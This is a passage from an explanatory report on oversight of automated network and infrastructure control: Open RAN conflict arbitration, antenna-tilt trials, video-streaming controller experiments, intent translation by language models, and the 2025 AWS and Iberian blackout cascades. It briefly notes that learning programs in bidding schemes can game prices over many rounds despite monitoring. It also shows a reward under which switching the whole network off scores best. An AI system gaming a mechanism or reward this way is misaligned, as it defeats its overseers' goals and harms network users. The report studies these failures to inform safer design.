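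An arbiter chooses the best combination from all the proposals. In the two-cell example, suppose that putting B to sleep saves 600 watts and leaves A 10 phones over the load balancer's limit. If the arbiter counts each extra phone as equivalent to 50 watts, the overload counts as 500 watts, less than the 600 saved, so B sleeps. At 70 watts per phone, the overload counts as 700 watts and B stays awake. Either choice stops the oscillation, but the value given to each phone determines whether users or the electricity bill take priority. Janz and colleagues warn that such formulas hide operational choices.

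The arbiter also needs to predict what each action will do. The design in *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) tests proposed actions on a digital twin and scores them for fairness, throughput or power use. *QACM* proposes an arbiter designed to meet each program's minimum service quality. Brach del Prever and colleagues object that QACM relies heavily on predictions of network performance, which are hard to make, and that it was tested only in a simplified simulation.

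Negotiation leaves more of the decision to the programs. *Conflict Management in the Near-RT-RIC of Open RAN* (2023) applies bargaining methods from game theory, and other designs have programs bid for capacity. Janz and colleagues cite research showing that a market can match a fully informed central planner if services depend on each other in a simple branching structure. With more tangled dependencies, prices may never settle. Radio control probably has tangled dependencies, because neighbouring cells interfere with one another in every direction. The market result also covers only one round of bidding. Programs that keep learning can find ways to profit over many rounds, and the research found that monitoring alone does not deter them.

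Joint training means training learned controllers together until they stop interfering with each other. Brach del Prever and colleagues note that this requires coordination between suppliers who normally train their controllers separately. Replacing one controller could also mean retraining the others. Janz and colleagues would use joint training only as a supplement where contracts promise a certain level of service.

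They recommend combining several methods. Fixed limits first exclude unsafe actions, an arbiter or negotiation chooses among the rest, and a digital twin tests the choice. If the network still gets worse, it returns to its last good configuration and alerts an operator.

One of their examples shows why the last step is necessary. A network company gives more capacity to a slice that carries urgent traffic. Within a fraction of a second, the radio program takes resource blocks from a neighbouring slice. The program that reroutes traffic through the cables needs seconds or minutes to respond, while a third program is already admitting extra users. Meanwhile, the neighbouring slice misses its delay target. Every program has worked correctly and no single command looks wrong, so a person approving the commands one at a time would probably have approved them all.

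### Antenna tilt in Malaga

Changing one antenna's tilt can help its own cell and harm the next, so a learned tilt controller can create conflicts even when it is the only program adjusting the network. *AI*, an undated article by the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson, describes a live trial with the Spanish network company MásMóvil in Malaga. The controller adjusted 127 of the 267 4G cells in the trial area, in eight rounds over five weeks. Download throughput in busy hours rose by 12 per cent with a similar amount of traffic, and congestion fell almost to zero.

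The trial had several safeguards. The controller did its early, erratic learning in a simulator. On the live network, it changed the tilts in small steps and measured the result before changing them again. Its reward for each cell also included the effect on the closest neighbours, which discouraged it from improving one cell in ways that harmed them.

No expert reviewed the changes before they took effect, although the four or five days between rounds left enough time. At two minutes per cell, an engineer could have checked all 127 proposals in just over four hours. Ericsson mentions no automatic return to the old tilts if service had worsened. It also gives no results for the 140 cells that the controller left alone, so readers cannot tell how much throughput would have changed without the new tilts.

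In a second trial, with Swisscom in Switzerland, the power controller learned away from the live network. Ericsson calculated new power levels for 100 cells in an emulator built from the network's own data, then applied the final values to the live network. After these changes and a round of tilt changes, transmit power was 10 per cent lower and throughput 12 per cent higher. Further rounds brought the power reduction to 20 per cent, but the gain in throughput shrank to 5.5 per cent.

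Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues at Ericsson had earlier proposed a stronger safeguard in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (2020). In their design, a safety layer continuously compares the learned controller with safe baseline controllers and decides which tilt changes go ahead. *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reported that fear of degraded service had until then kept RL tilt control out of real networks.

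### Live use and the record of failures

Ericsson now sells reinforcement-learning control of antenna tilt as an rApp. Rakuten Symphony's *AI models in production* (2024) reports that a tilt model had been live in Japan for two years, with 25 per cent better use of the radio spectrum. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Verizon and Ericsson Advance AI-Native RAN Operations with Nationwide EIC Rollout* reports that Verizon is introducing Ericsson's automation platform across the United States, and that a program that reshapes cells has raised download throughput there by up to 8.9 per cent.

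Mixing suppliers is more recent. In July 2025, AT&T (2025) announced what it called the first use of a third-party rApp to optimise a live production network. It may therefore still be uncommon for several suppliers' programs to control the same live cells, which is the situation that conflict researchers worry about.

None of these studies and company accounts reports a field failure caused by conflicting learned controllers, although cascades between conventional automated systems have caused well-documented outages. As with data-centre cooling, the lack of reported failures is weak evidence of safety. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* notes that real conflicts are hard to obtain for research because they may not appear even when several xApps are running. An oscillation like the one between cells A and B would also be easy to miss, since users would experience slow data and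 a few dropped calls rather than an outage.

### The Puffer trial and what followed

The company figures come from comparisons without random assignment. A much stricter test of learned control was done in a related field, video streaming. A streaming service cuts video into chunks a few seconds long and stores each at several quality levels. A controller picks the level for each chunk. The video stalls if the level is too high for the connection, and the picture is needlessly poor if it is too low.

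Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, built Puffer, a free website that streamed live television to the public. It randomly assigned each viewing session to a controller without telling the viewer which one. The main experiment, in 2019, compared five controllers over 637,189 streams:

| Controller | Method | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | Simple rule based on how much video is waiting to play | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
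| MPC-HM | Planning with a simple forecast of connection speed | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | A more cautious version of MPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |
| Pensieve | RL in a simulator | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| Fugu | Planning with a learned forecast | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |

Pensieve had beaten the simple rule in earlier tests, mostly in emulation. On Puffer, its picture quality was worse, and its small advantage in stalls was within the margin of error. Fugu did best overall. Its neural network only predicted how long each chunk would take to arrive, and a conventional planner made the decisions. The team trained the network on Puffer's own traffic. When they trained the same design in an emulator instead, it performed far worse on Puffer than every other controller.

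Pensieve improved when the team retrained it on more realistic data, the connection speeds recorded at Puffer, but it remained significantly worse than the simple rule. A recording of past speeds leaves out some of what happens on a real connection, such as how speed depends on chunk size. Yan and colleagues also calculated from the trial that it takes about two years of viewing time to distinguish reliably between two controllers that differ by 15 per cent.

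Fugu's developers retrained it every day to guard against distribution shift but found no benefit over versions up to 11 months old. Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever (2024) examined almost 900 days of this retraining in *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning*. It had improved picture quality by 0.17 per cent and reduced stalls by about 4 per cent. They attributed these small gains to the random choice of training examples, most of which came from ordinary sessions from which Fugu had little left to learn. Their system kept the unusual examples and retrained only when it had collected enough new ones. Over nine months on Puffer, it retrained seven times and stalled 14 per cent less than a version that was never retrained, with slightly lower picture quality.

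*Plume* (Patel, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to RL. Slow connections made up less than a fifth of Puffer's recordings, so a controller in training rarely met the conditions that cause stalls. The team sorted the recordings into groups and trained the controller more on those it could learn most from. The resulting controller, Gelato, ran on Puffer for more than a year, delivering a better picture than the previous best controllers and stalling 78 per cent less than Fugu. Like Pensieve, Gelato had learned in a simulator, so simulated training can carry over to real connections if it includes enough difficult ones.

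## Intent-based network management: stating the goal and leaving the means to the system

Engineers usually write the goal of a mobile-network controller into a rule or a reward before they install it. Network companies would like operators to set goals while the network is running, in something close to ordinary language, and leave the choice of settings to software. The industry calls this intent-based networking. Most published measurements concern one part of it, translating sentences into targets that software can check, and they come from prepared test sentences rather than live networks.

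### What makes an instruction an intent

The usual reference is RFC 9315, *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022), which records the consensus of a research group at the Internet Research Task Force. It defines intent as a set of goals and outcomes for a network, stated "in a declarative manner without specifying how to achieve or implement them". TM Forum, an association of network companies and their suppliers, defines intent similarly but also mentions constraints, according to *Intent-Based Network for RAN Management with Large Language Models* (2025).

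Take the intent "keep video delay under 20 milliseconds for 95 per cent of users at the lowest energy use". An engineer could pursue the same result in other ways:

| Kind of instruction | Example | Who works out the means |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Set cell 3 to transmit at 20 watts | The engineer |
| Policy | If delay in a cell passes 18 ms, wake the nearest sleeping cell | The engineer, in advance |
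| Intent | Keep video delay under 20 ms for 95 per cent of users at the lowest energy use | The system, while running |
| Reward | r = −P − 10m | The controller, in training |

In the reward, P is the power in kilowatts, and m is 1 if fewer than 95 per cent of users are under 20 ms and 0 otherwise.

A policy specifies what happens in given circumstances, but not the result it is meant to achieve. When two policies conflict, a person or an outside program has to choose between them, because neither policy includes its purpose. Clemm and colleagues therefore exclude rules such as "send an alert when a link is too busy" from their definition of intent, however useful they are.

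A reward and an intent both specify a result without specifying how to achieve it. But a learned controller is trained to fit its reward, so an operator who wants a different result usually has to wait for engineers to retrain it. She can read, change or withdraw an intent within hours, and the system can prompt her to clarify it before acting. A reward also assigns a number to every outcome, whereas an intent may leave many acceptable outcomes unranked.

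Software still has to translate an intent into a formula it can calculate, which may well be a reward like the one in the table. Anything missing from the intent will also be missing from the formula, unless someone notices the gap during the translation.

### From a sentence to a running network

Suppose that three cells serve 1,000 people on video calls. Cells 1 and 2 cover a town with 950 of them, and cell 3 covers a hillside with the other 50. The intent passes through six steps:

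1. Expression: the operator types the sentence. Clemm and colleagues want this to be "one touch but not one shot". She hands over the work once, but only after the system has asked about anything unclear.
2. Translation: software turns the sentence into a target (delay under 20 ms for at least 95 per cent of users) and a quantity to minimise (the power that the three cells draw).
3. Feasibility and conflict check: software estimates whether the cells can meet the target, and compares it with intents already in force, such as a promise of under 10 ms to the town's hospital.
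4. Enactment: controllers change transmit power, handover thresholds and sleep settings.
5. Assurance: the system measures the delay and compares it with the target. If only 93 per cent of users are under 20 ms, it returns to step 4.
6. Report: the operator sees the result in the terms of her sentence, for example "95 per cent under 20 ms, 2.4 kilowatts", and can revise the intent.

An intent stays in force until someone withdraws it. A network that meets its intent in March may miss it by June because people or programs have made small changes for other reasons. Clemm and colleagues call this intent drift, and it is one reason assurance has to be continuous.

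Steps 4 and 5 form an inner loop that runs without a person. In an outer loop, the operator reads the report and adjusts the goal. She normally sees none of the system's actions in the inner loop, so the quality of her oversight depends on how well the goal is worded and how good the report is.

### Two settings that satisfy the same sentence

The three cells could meet the target in very different ways. In this invented comparison, no other setting that meets the target uses less power:

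| | All cells awake | Hillside cell asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Power of cells 1 and 2 | 800 W each | 1,150 W each |
| Power of cell 3 | 800 W | 100 W |
| Total power | 2,400 W | 2,400 W |
| Delay for 950 town users | 18 ms | 12 ms |
| Delay for 50 hillside users | 24 ms | 400 ms |
| Users under 20 ms | 95 per cent | 95 per cent |

Both settings satisfy the goal as written. The first slightly slows calls for people on the hillside, while the second leaves them hardly able to hold a conversation because their phones have to reach a distant mast in the town.

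Suppose that cells 1 and 2 could run at 1,100 watts each while the hillside cell sleeps, with a delay of 15 ms in the town. Total power would fall to 2,300 watts, and "at the lowest energy use" would then require the setting that leaves the hillside with inadequate service. The reward for the 17 tap changers only failed to discourage unnecessary moves, whereas this instruction favours a harmful setting.

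The operator could add "and under 50 ms for everyone". That rules out the sleeping cell, but it may also make the intent impossible to meet, because somebody in a cellar will have a poor connection whatever the network does. Targets use percentages to allow for such users, but a percentage does not distinguish them from users who have a poor connection because of the system's decisions.

The sentence leaves at least four questions open:

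| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Which users? | If all 20,000 subscribers count, and idle phones count as under 20 ms, all 1,000 callers can be over the limit |
| What time window? | Five per cent of a day is 72 minutes, so if calls are spread evenly, a daily average allows everyone's calls to fail for over an hour |
| What yields first? | When a cell breaks down, the system has to sacrifice either delay or energy |
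| What must never be touched? | The hillside cell may be the only one that can carry emergency calls from there |

The third question can have an absurd answer. Suppose cell 2 breaks down and the target can no longer be met. Under the reward r = −P − 10m, a controller that keeps trying with 2.4 kilowatts earns −12.4, while one that puts all three cells to sleep uses 0.3 kilowatts and earns −10.3. The formula matches the sentence while the target is achievable, but once it is not, switching the network off earns the highest reward.

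### How well language models translate intents

*Intent-Based Network for RAN Management with Large Language Models* treats translation as the most critical and complex step of the cycle. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of this step. The team tested ten small language models that a network company could run on its own hardware. Each request asked for a program to run on one of six computers, four near the users (the "edge") and two in a central cloud. The model had to turn the request into exact requirements, using a snapshot of the computers' current state.

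Of the 716 requests, 195 were faulty. They were ambiguous, contradictory or garbled, or they asked for something the system did not support. The correct response to these was to return no requirements.

The team scored the valid requests with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model produces most of the correct requirements and few wrong ones. The best model reached 0.943, about the same as an earlier system built on the commercial model GPT-4.1 mini. However, a request is safe to carry out only if every requirement is right, and the best model achieved that for 87.9 per cent of the 521 valid requests and made errors in the other 63.

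The errors were of several kinds:

| Error | Example | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value from the snapshot | Asked for the lowest memory use, a model gave 18 per cent, the chosen computer's storage use, instead of 34.27 | Four leading models scored 0.69 to 0.74 on values they had to look up, against 0.92 to 1.00 on values in the request |
| Invented requirement or value | Asked to keep processor use below 40 per cent, a model added that the program must run at the edge | About 1 per cent of answers at best, 61 per cent for the weakest model family |
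| Contradiction accepted | The request demands both edge and cloud | The best model rejected 10 of 12 such requests |
| Faulty part dropped | The model keeps the one readable requirement and ignores the rest | The most common wrong response to faulty requests |

The best models rejected up to 191 of the 195 faulty requests, but only when the prompt contained worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. With plain instructions, the rejection rate ranged from 0 to 80 per cent.

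Ahmed and colleagues also tested the effect of wording by rewriting every request in three ways that kept its meaning: with some chat around it, in a different order, and as a hurried list with typing errors. They tested four of the stronger models with four kinds of prompt. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the models rejected fewer faulty requests than they had with the original wording, by up to 18.8 percentage points. Reordered requests and hurried lists hid contradictions, while polite opening and closing sentences made garbled requests look normal. An operator is most likely to write a hurried list during an incident, when a wrong translation could do the most damage.

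*NetInspector* (2026) found much lower scores on a different set of network intents. Models given instructions or a few examples scored only 0.10 to 0.19, and adding relevant examples from a database raised this to 0.53 to 0.57. GPT-4.1 with extra training on the task reached 0.67, only slightly better than the 0.60 of an older kind of neural network. Of the requirements the trained GPT-4.1 produced, 89 per cent were correct, but it found only 53 per cent of those it should have. Missing requirements are harder for an operator to spot than wrong ones, because they leave nothing on the screen to check.

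The gap between the two studies is probably due largely to the task. Ahmed and colleagues gave their models a fixed format and a short list of supported measurements to choose from. Larger current models would probably do better in both studies. Ahmed and colleagues still recommend using conventional software to check looked-up values and find contradictions, which is sensible because neither check needs a language model.

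*Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026) examines whether a model's uncertainty can warn of a bad translation before anyone uses it. The model generates 5, 10 or 30 configurations for the same intent, and the smaller numbers worked nearly as well. If six of ten translations took "users" to mean callers and four took it to mean subscribers, the operator would know which word to clarify. The method would give no warning if all ten made the same wrong assumption.

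### When intents conflict

Intents can conflict even when each is translated perfectly. Johnston, Niemöller and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous network operations*, give the example of an energy-saving intent and a service intent that a network cannot fulfil together. They work for Ericsson, which sells software for managing intents. In their design, the system checks whether each part of the network has the capacity for a new intent before accepting it. This prevents some conflicts, but the system cannot predict all of them at this stage.

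For indirect conflicts, Johnston and colleagues propose an "impact map", a model of how each action affects measurements in its own cell and in neighbouring cells. An optimiser can then arbitrate by choosing the combination of actions with the best total score.

Network companies can also give each program sole authority over certain settings. This stops programs from issuing contradictory commands but does not settle which program's goal matters more. To rank the goals, Johnston and colleagues rely on priorities set by the network company, or on utility functions, which express the business value of each outcome as a number. A utility function is very similar to a reward, so an intent-based system can still present the operator with the design problem that intents were supposed to remove.

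### TM Forum's levels of autonomy

TM Forum publishes a scale that describes how much of this work passes from people to software. It runs from 0 to 5, like the one for self-driving cars. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) names the levels. 3GPP, which writes the technical standards for mobile networks, divides the work at each level into five tasks in its *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*.

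| Level | Carry out changes | Notice events | Find causes | Decide | Handle intents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1, assisted | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2, partial autonomy | System | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3, conditional autonomy | System | System | Both | Both | People |
| 4, high autonomy | System | System | System | System | Both |
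| 5, full autonomy | System | System | System | System | System |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for oversight, because people stop taking part in decisions and work mainly through intents. 3GPP adds that a decision reviewed by a person overrides the system's decision at every level. The operator therefore keeps formal authority, but at Level 4 she can overrule a decision only if she learns of it.

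TM Forum applies Level 4 to "select scenarios", each a combination of one task and one part of the network, rather than to a whole network (Telecoms Tech News, 2026). In June 2026, the Australian company NBN Co and Ericsson received an award for managing a weather condition that bends radio signals and disturbs wireless broadband. According to Ericsson, the system predicts the problem, finds the cause and applies a fix, with automatic rollback and without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". Operators still have to handle anything outside that flow, and the announcement does not establish how often that happens.

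By June 2026, TM Forum had made 40 such awards to 17 network companies. It made more than 35 at an event in Asia that November, according to TeleSemana's *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026). Whole companies are much further behind. In a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21 per cent put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19 per cent a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. In an IBM survey, 6 per cent of network companies reported Level 4.

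An Accenture study, also reported by Fierce Network, placed 79 per cent of companies at Level 0 or 1, whereas TM Forum places most companies between Levels 2 and 3. These findings can hardly both be right. TM Forum found its own evaluation tool too subjective, so small changes from year to year mean little.

Suppliers have a strong interest in the scale, because a company that wants to move up it will usually have to buy software. Huawei, Ericsson and ZTE all contributed to TM Forum's blueprint, which lists 17 contributors from Huawei, more than from any network company. Jörg Niemöller of Ericsson, who co-wrote *Autonomous network operations*, is also lead author of TM Forum's guides and models on intent. TM Forum passes the contact details of people who request its 2026 progress report to a sponsor. These ties may explain why the scale measures how much work people have given up rather than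 how well the network runs afterwards, though they don't make the definitions wrong.

### What NGMN and Ericsson expect of people

*Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from the Next Generation Mobile Networks Alliance (NGMN), discusses AI agents that receive intents and divide the work among themselves. It distinguishes a lasting intent, such as keeping delay at 15 ms, from the short-lived goals an agent sets itself to fulfil it. Agents may choose those goals, but business priorities, risk tolerance and approval rules should stay with the network company. NGMN represents mainly network companies, although Computer Weekly's *AI-driven operating model key to cloud-native, autonomous networks* notes that its members also include suppliers and manufacturers.

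NGMN distinguishes between a human "in the loop", who has a part in the process, such as approving an action, and a human "on the loop", who steps in only in exceptional circumstances. It recommends starting with supervised operation and giving agents more freedom as they earn trust. Operators should also have a kill switch that shuts agents down in an orderly way, protecting the live network and saving the logs. NGMN also recommends that monitoring continue after approval, because an agent that keeps learning may no longer pass a test it passed earlier.

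NGMN finds that existing frameworks do not sufficiently address how engineers should receive an agent's requests for help, or how they should check, override and adjust its decisions while it runs. Many of the necessary screens and controls do not exist yet. This is a serious gap in a plan that involves people only in exceptional cases, because that is when they will need the controls most.

Johnston and colleagues propose four stages, in which the system observes, then recommends, then acts with approval, and finally acts alone. Operators should be able to override actions, pause the automation and see which alternatives the system considered. Ericsson's *Networks that reason and act* (2026) adds that agents must turn to people when a situation is beyond them, instead of inventing a solution. It also calls for a separate check of each proposed action and its expected result before the agent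 acts.

These are sound requirements, but neither Ericsson paper reports testing whether operators can use such controls in time. *Networks that reason and act* is also partly a sales document. Its opening chapter promises lower costs and new revenue, and suggests that agents could resolve up to 70 per cent of routine incidents.

T-Mobile reports that its automated network made about 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026, too many for people to approve one by one. But Telecoms Tech News reports that a research firm that follows 50 network companies found none that had removed human reviewers from exception handling. TM Forum has also become more cautious. It urged network companies to limit agents' authority and verify their actions, according to *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* (Daws, 2026).

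### What intents reveal about giving goals to infrastructure agents

Explicit priorities help. An operator who ranks "no caller above 50 ms" ahead of saving energy rules out putting the hillside cell to sleep, which the original sentence allowed. Clemm and colleagues include priorities in several of their examples, such as avoiding one manufacturer's equipment even if service gets worse.

However, a ranking sets the order of the goals but not how much of one to give up for another. Suppose 949 of the 1,000 callers have a delay under 20 ms, one short of the required 95 per cent, and waking a spare cell, which draws 800 watts, would bring in one more. A system that always puts delay before energy will wake the cell for that one caller. Numerical weights could prevent this, but then 95 per cent would no longer be a firm limit.

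A limit can also shift over time if it is defined relative to past performance. Another example from Clemm and colleagues allows the network to trade away service quality until it is 20 per cent worse than its historical average. If the system recalculated that average each month using only the previous month, quality could fall from 100 to just over 80, and then to just over 64, without breaking the rule. Priorities are still worth stating, but firm limits should be fixed numbers, separate from the goals that the system may trade against each other.

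A system should also be able to reply that a goal cannot be met. Otherwise it has to act on the impossible goal, and the results can be bad, as with the reward that favoured switching off all three cells. A useful reply would include the nearest alternative, such as "80 per cent is possible with the remaining cells".

If a system can refuse goals it cannot meet, an operator under pressure may lower the target until the system accepts it. A cautious system may also refuse goals it could have met, and operators would then learn to work around it. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning led one model to reject 6.9 per cent of valid requests, though two of the stronger models rejected none. These tests are only indirect evidence, because they covered faulty wording rather than clear requests that exceed a network's capacity. The option to refuse is still worth having, because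 lowering a target leaves a record of who lowered it and when, while a goal the system misses without reporting it may leave no record.

It is less clear that assurance checks only what the operator stated and the system measured, but the hillside example supports this claim. At a delay of 400 ms, the 50 callers there would soon hang up. A system that measures only active calls would then report that 100 per cent of users had delays under 20 ms, an improvement caused by the service failure.

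But networks collect far more data than any one intent requires. Clemm and colleagues want systems to detect abnormal behaviour automatically and return to an earlier safe state, and NGMN wants similar monitoring of agents. An alarm for unusual traffic might well detect that traffic from the hillside had stopped. It would be less likely to do so if the cell had slept every evening since the system was installed, because the lack of traffic would then look normal. The claim is therefore right about comparing the network with the intent but too strong about monitoring as a whole, although all monitoring is limited to the data that is collected.

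Unstated expectations remain the main difficulty. An engineer would not cut off service to a hillside to save 100 watts, but would not think to say so when writing the intent. The managers in the commercial cooling trial had the same trouble with their limits. They had never had to list them, though they recognised them when they saw them broken.

A capable language model might supply what the operator left out, since it has learned from a great deal of text what people usually want. This is a good reason to expect progress, but filling in such gaps conflicts with the aim of avoiding hallucinations. Ahmed and colleagues count any requirement that neither the request nor the snapshot supports as a hallucination. By that standard, a model that added a 50 ms limit to protect the hillside callers would be making the same kind of error as the one that invented an edge location. Operators sometimes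 want such additions, but it is impossible to tell when from the request alone.

The safest course is for the system to propose the addition and let the operator decide. That works for a few important questions, but an operator who has to answer ten for every intent will probably start accepting the suggestions without reading them. Standing limits reduce the number of questions. Clemm and colleagues suggest a deeper level of intent for security that overrides ordinary intents and cannot be changed by ordinary operations. A network company could protect emergency calls in the same way.

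However, standing limits cover only the expectations that someone has thought of. Researchers can measure and reduce translation errors because every test sentence has a correct answer to compare with, but they have no such answer for an expectation that nobody has written down. The operator may discover that expectation only when the network violates it.

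## Two cascades in conventional automation: AWS in October 2025 and Iberia in April 2025

Intent-based systems leave a fast inner loop to software and expect a person to step in in exceptional situations. Two large failures in 2025 tested that expectation, although neither involved a learned controller. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing over the internet, the software followed rules that engineers had written. The grid in Spain and Portugal relied on conventional automatic devices and operators who switched equipment by hand. The cases are useful here because investigators have published detailed accounts of how closed loops can fail together, even when most of them work as designed.

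### How AWS lost the address of its own database

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. In AWS's Northern Virginia region, DNS translated DynamoDB's name into the addresses of a large, changing group of load balancers, which spread incoming requests over many servers.

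AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the automation that kept these directory entries current. A program called the Planner monitored the load balancers and regularly produced a new plan listing which load balancers to use and each one's share of traffic. Three identical programs called Enactors, each in a separate group of data centres, picked up the latest plan and wrote it into the directory one entry at a time. If one Enactor failed, the other two could carry on.

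Before it started writing, an Enactor checked once that its plan was newer than the one in force. This was normally enough, because writing a plan took little time. On the night of 19 October 2025, however, one Enactor ran into unusually long delays. The plan numbers below are invented, but the sequence is the one that AWS reports:

| Step | What happened | Plan in force for DynamoDB's main entry |
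|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enactor A took plan 110, confirmed that it was newer than 109 and began writing | 109 |
| 2 | A ran into delays while the Planner produced plans up to 140 | 109 |
| 3 | Enactor B took plan 140 and quickly wrote it to every entry | 140 |
| 4 | B started a clean-up of very old plans, just as A reached the main entry and wrote plan 110 over plan 140 | 110 |
| 5 | The clean-up deleted plan 110 | None |

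The deletion removed every address from the main entry. It also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply a later plan, so engineers had to repair the entry by hand.

Engineers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which program acts first. A's check was correct when A made it, but it was out of date by the time A wrote to the main entry. Repeating the check as part of every write would have stopped A from applying the old plan. A rule against deleting any plan still in use would have left the old plan in force, but it would have prevented the empty record. The fault could occur only with at least two Enactors, so the redundancy that protected AWS against a broken Enactor made this failure possible.

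### How the failure spread to servers and load balancers

Engineers restored DynamoDB in a little over two and a half hours, but the wider outage lasted more than fourteen:

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's main directory entry becomes empty |
| 12:38 am | Engineers identify the directory as the source |
| 1:15 am | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair key tools |
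| 2:25 am | Engineers finish restoring the directory information |
| 4:14 am | Engineers restrict new work for the server-management system and begin restarting parts of it |
| 5:28 am | New virtual servers start again, but their network settings arrive late |
| 6:52 am | Monitoring detects the load-balancer problem |
| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 10:36 am | Network settings reach new servers at normal speed |
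| 1:50 pm | The virtual-server service is back to normal |
| 2:09 pm | Engineers switch automatic failover back on |

The second stage affected EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Its management system holds a lease on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes through a check that depends on DynamoDB. Virtual servers already running stayed up, but the leases gradually expired, and AWS could not start new virtual servers on machines without a lease.

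When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts expired before the system could complete them, and each expired attempt added another to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system can process 100 renewals a minute and that an attempt expires after 5 minutes. It can keep up only if

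queue length ÷ processing rate < expiry time,

which here means fewer than 500 attempts in the queue. With 10,000 waiting, the system completes the first 500 and then spends its time on attempts that have already expired, while their replacements join the back of the queue. Repairing DynamoDB could not end this. AWS had no established procedure for it either, and engineers tried several remedies before they restricted incoming work and restarted machines to empty the queues.

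By then, the delay had created another backlog, in the program that sends network settings to new servers, so some servers went into service before they could communicate properly. AWS's load balancers repeatedly test each machine and take it out of service if it does not respond. Because of the missing settings, these health checks sometimes failed on healthy machines and then passed the next time, so machines kept leaving and rejoining.

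This switching overloaded the health-check system, and its checks slowed down. The delays triggered automatic failover, which moves traffic away from a whole group of data centres. For some customers, the remaining machines could not carry the load. At 9:36 am, nearly three hours after monitoring had detected the problem, engineers switched off the failover. All the healthy capacity returned to service and the connection errors stopped.

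AWS's customer-support site failed in a different way. It moved to another region as designed, and engineers had built it to bypass the account-data system if that system did not respond. Instead, the system returned invalid responses, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* reports that some customers had problems for up to 15 hours. AWS finished restoring the last affected data-warehouse clusters at 4:05 am on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the first failure.

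### Limiting how much automation can remove

AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protections against wrong plans. It also promised to test recovery of the server-management system at scale and to limit incoming work in the network-settings system based on queue length.

The fix with the widest application is what AWS calls velocity control, a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger failover. If machines normally run at a fraction ρ of their capacity, and the automation removes a fraction f of them, each remaining machine runs at

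ρ/(1 − f).

If 100 machines are running at 60 per cent of capacity, removing 20 raises the load on the others to 75 per cent, which they can handle. Removing 50 raises it to 120 per cent. The overloaded machines then respond slowly, fail their health checks and leave service too, so the cascade continues. To prevent this, the limit on f, the fraction of machines removed, has to stay below 1 − ρ, where ρ is the initial load as a fraction of capacity. The limit should therefore be tighter at busy times.

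The limit does harm when the failures are real. If 30 of the 100 machines have broken down and the automation may remove only 20, the other 10 stay in service and about one connection in eight fails. Without the limit, the 70 working machines would run at 86 per cent of capacity and serve everyone. A designer who sets such a limit assumes that when many machines seem to fail at once, the checks are more likely to be at fault than the machines. That assumption would have been right in October 2025. A limit also gives people time to find out which is at fault.

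Unlike a limit on load balancers, a similar limit on the directory, such as never removing more than a fifth of the addresses at once, would have prevented the original failure, in which a single deletion removed every address. AWS has not specified its new protections, so it is unclear whether they include such a limit. The hospital's rule against changing the water temperature by more than half a degree at a time is the same kind of limit.

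### The Spanish grid before the blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators. The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the findings, describes a combination of causes centred on voltage control.

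In many countries, wind and solar plants bring rising voltage back down by absorbing more reactive power. Spanish rules instead required a fixed power factor, so a plant absorbed reactive power in proportion to its output, whatever the voltage. Fast automatic voltage control came mainly from conventional power stations, several of which supplied or absorbed less reactive power than the rules required.

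EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) adds that the number of large generators running to control voltage that day was the lowest recorded in 2025. EPRI, an American research institute, completed the review before the final report. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for it, and both have an interest in how people see the part that the grid company, Red Eléctrica, played in the blackout. One generator in the south had become unavailable the evening before the blackout. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight but concluded in the morning that it needed no replacement for the rest of the day, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025).

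Operators made up for the shortage of automatic control by switching lines and shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. There had been warnings that this might be too slow. On 22 April, the voltage in the south-west rose by about 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes, and two days later it fell about as fast. EPRI found that the voltage changed by about 45 kilovolts in five minutes on the morning of the blackout, after which some large consumers' protection equipment disconnected them from the grid.

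### Stopping the oscillations raised the voltage

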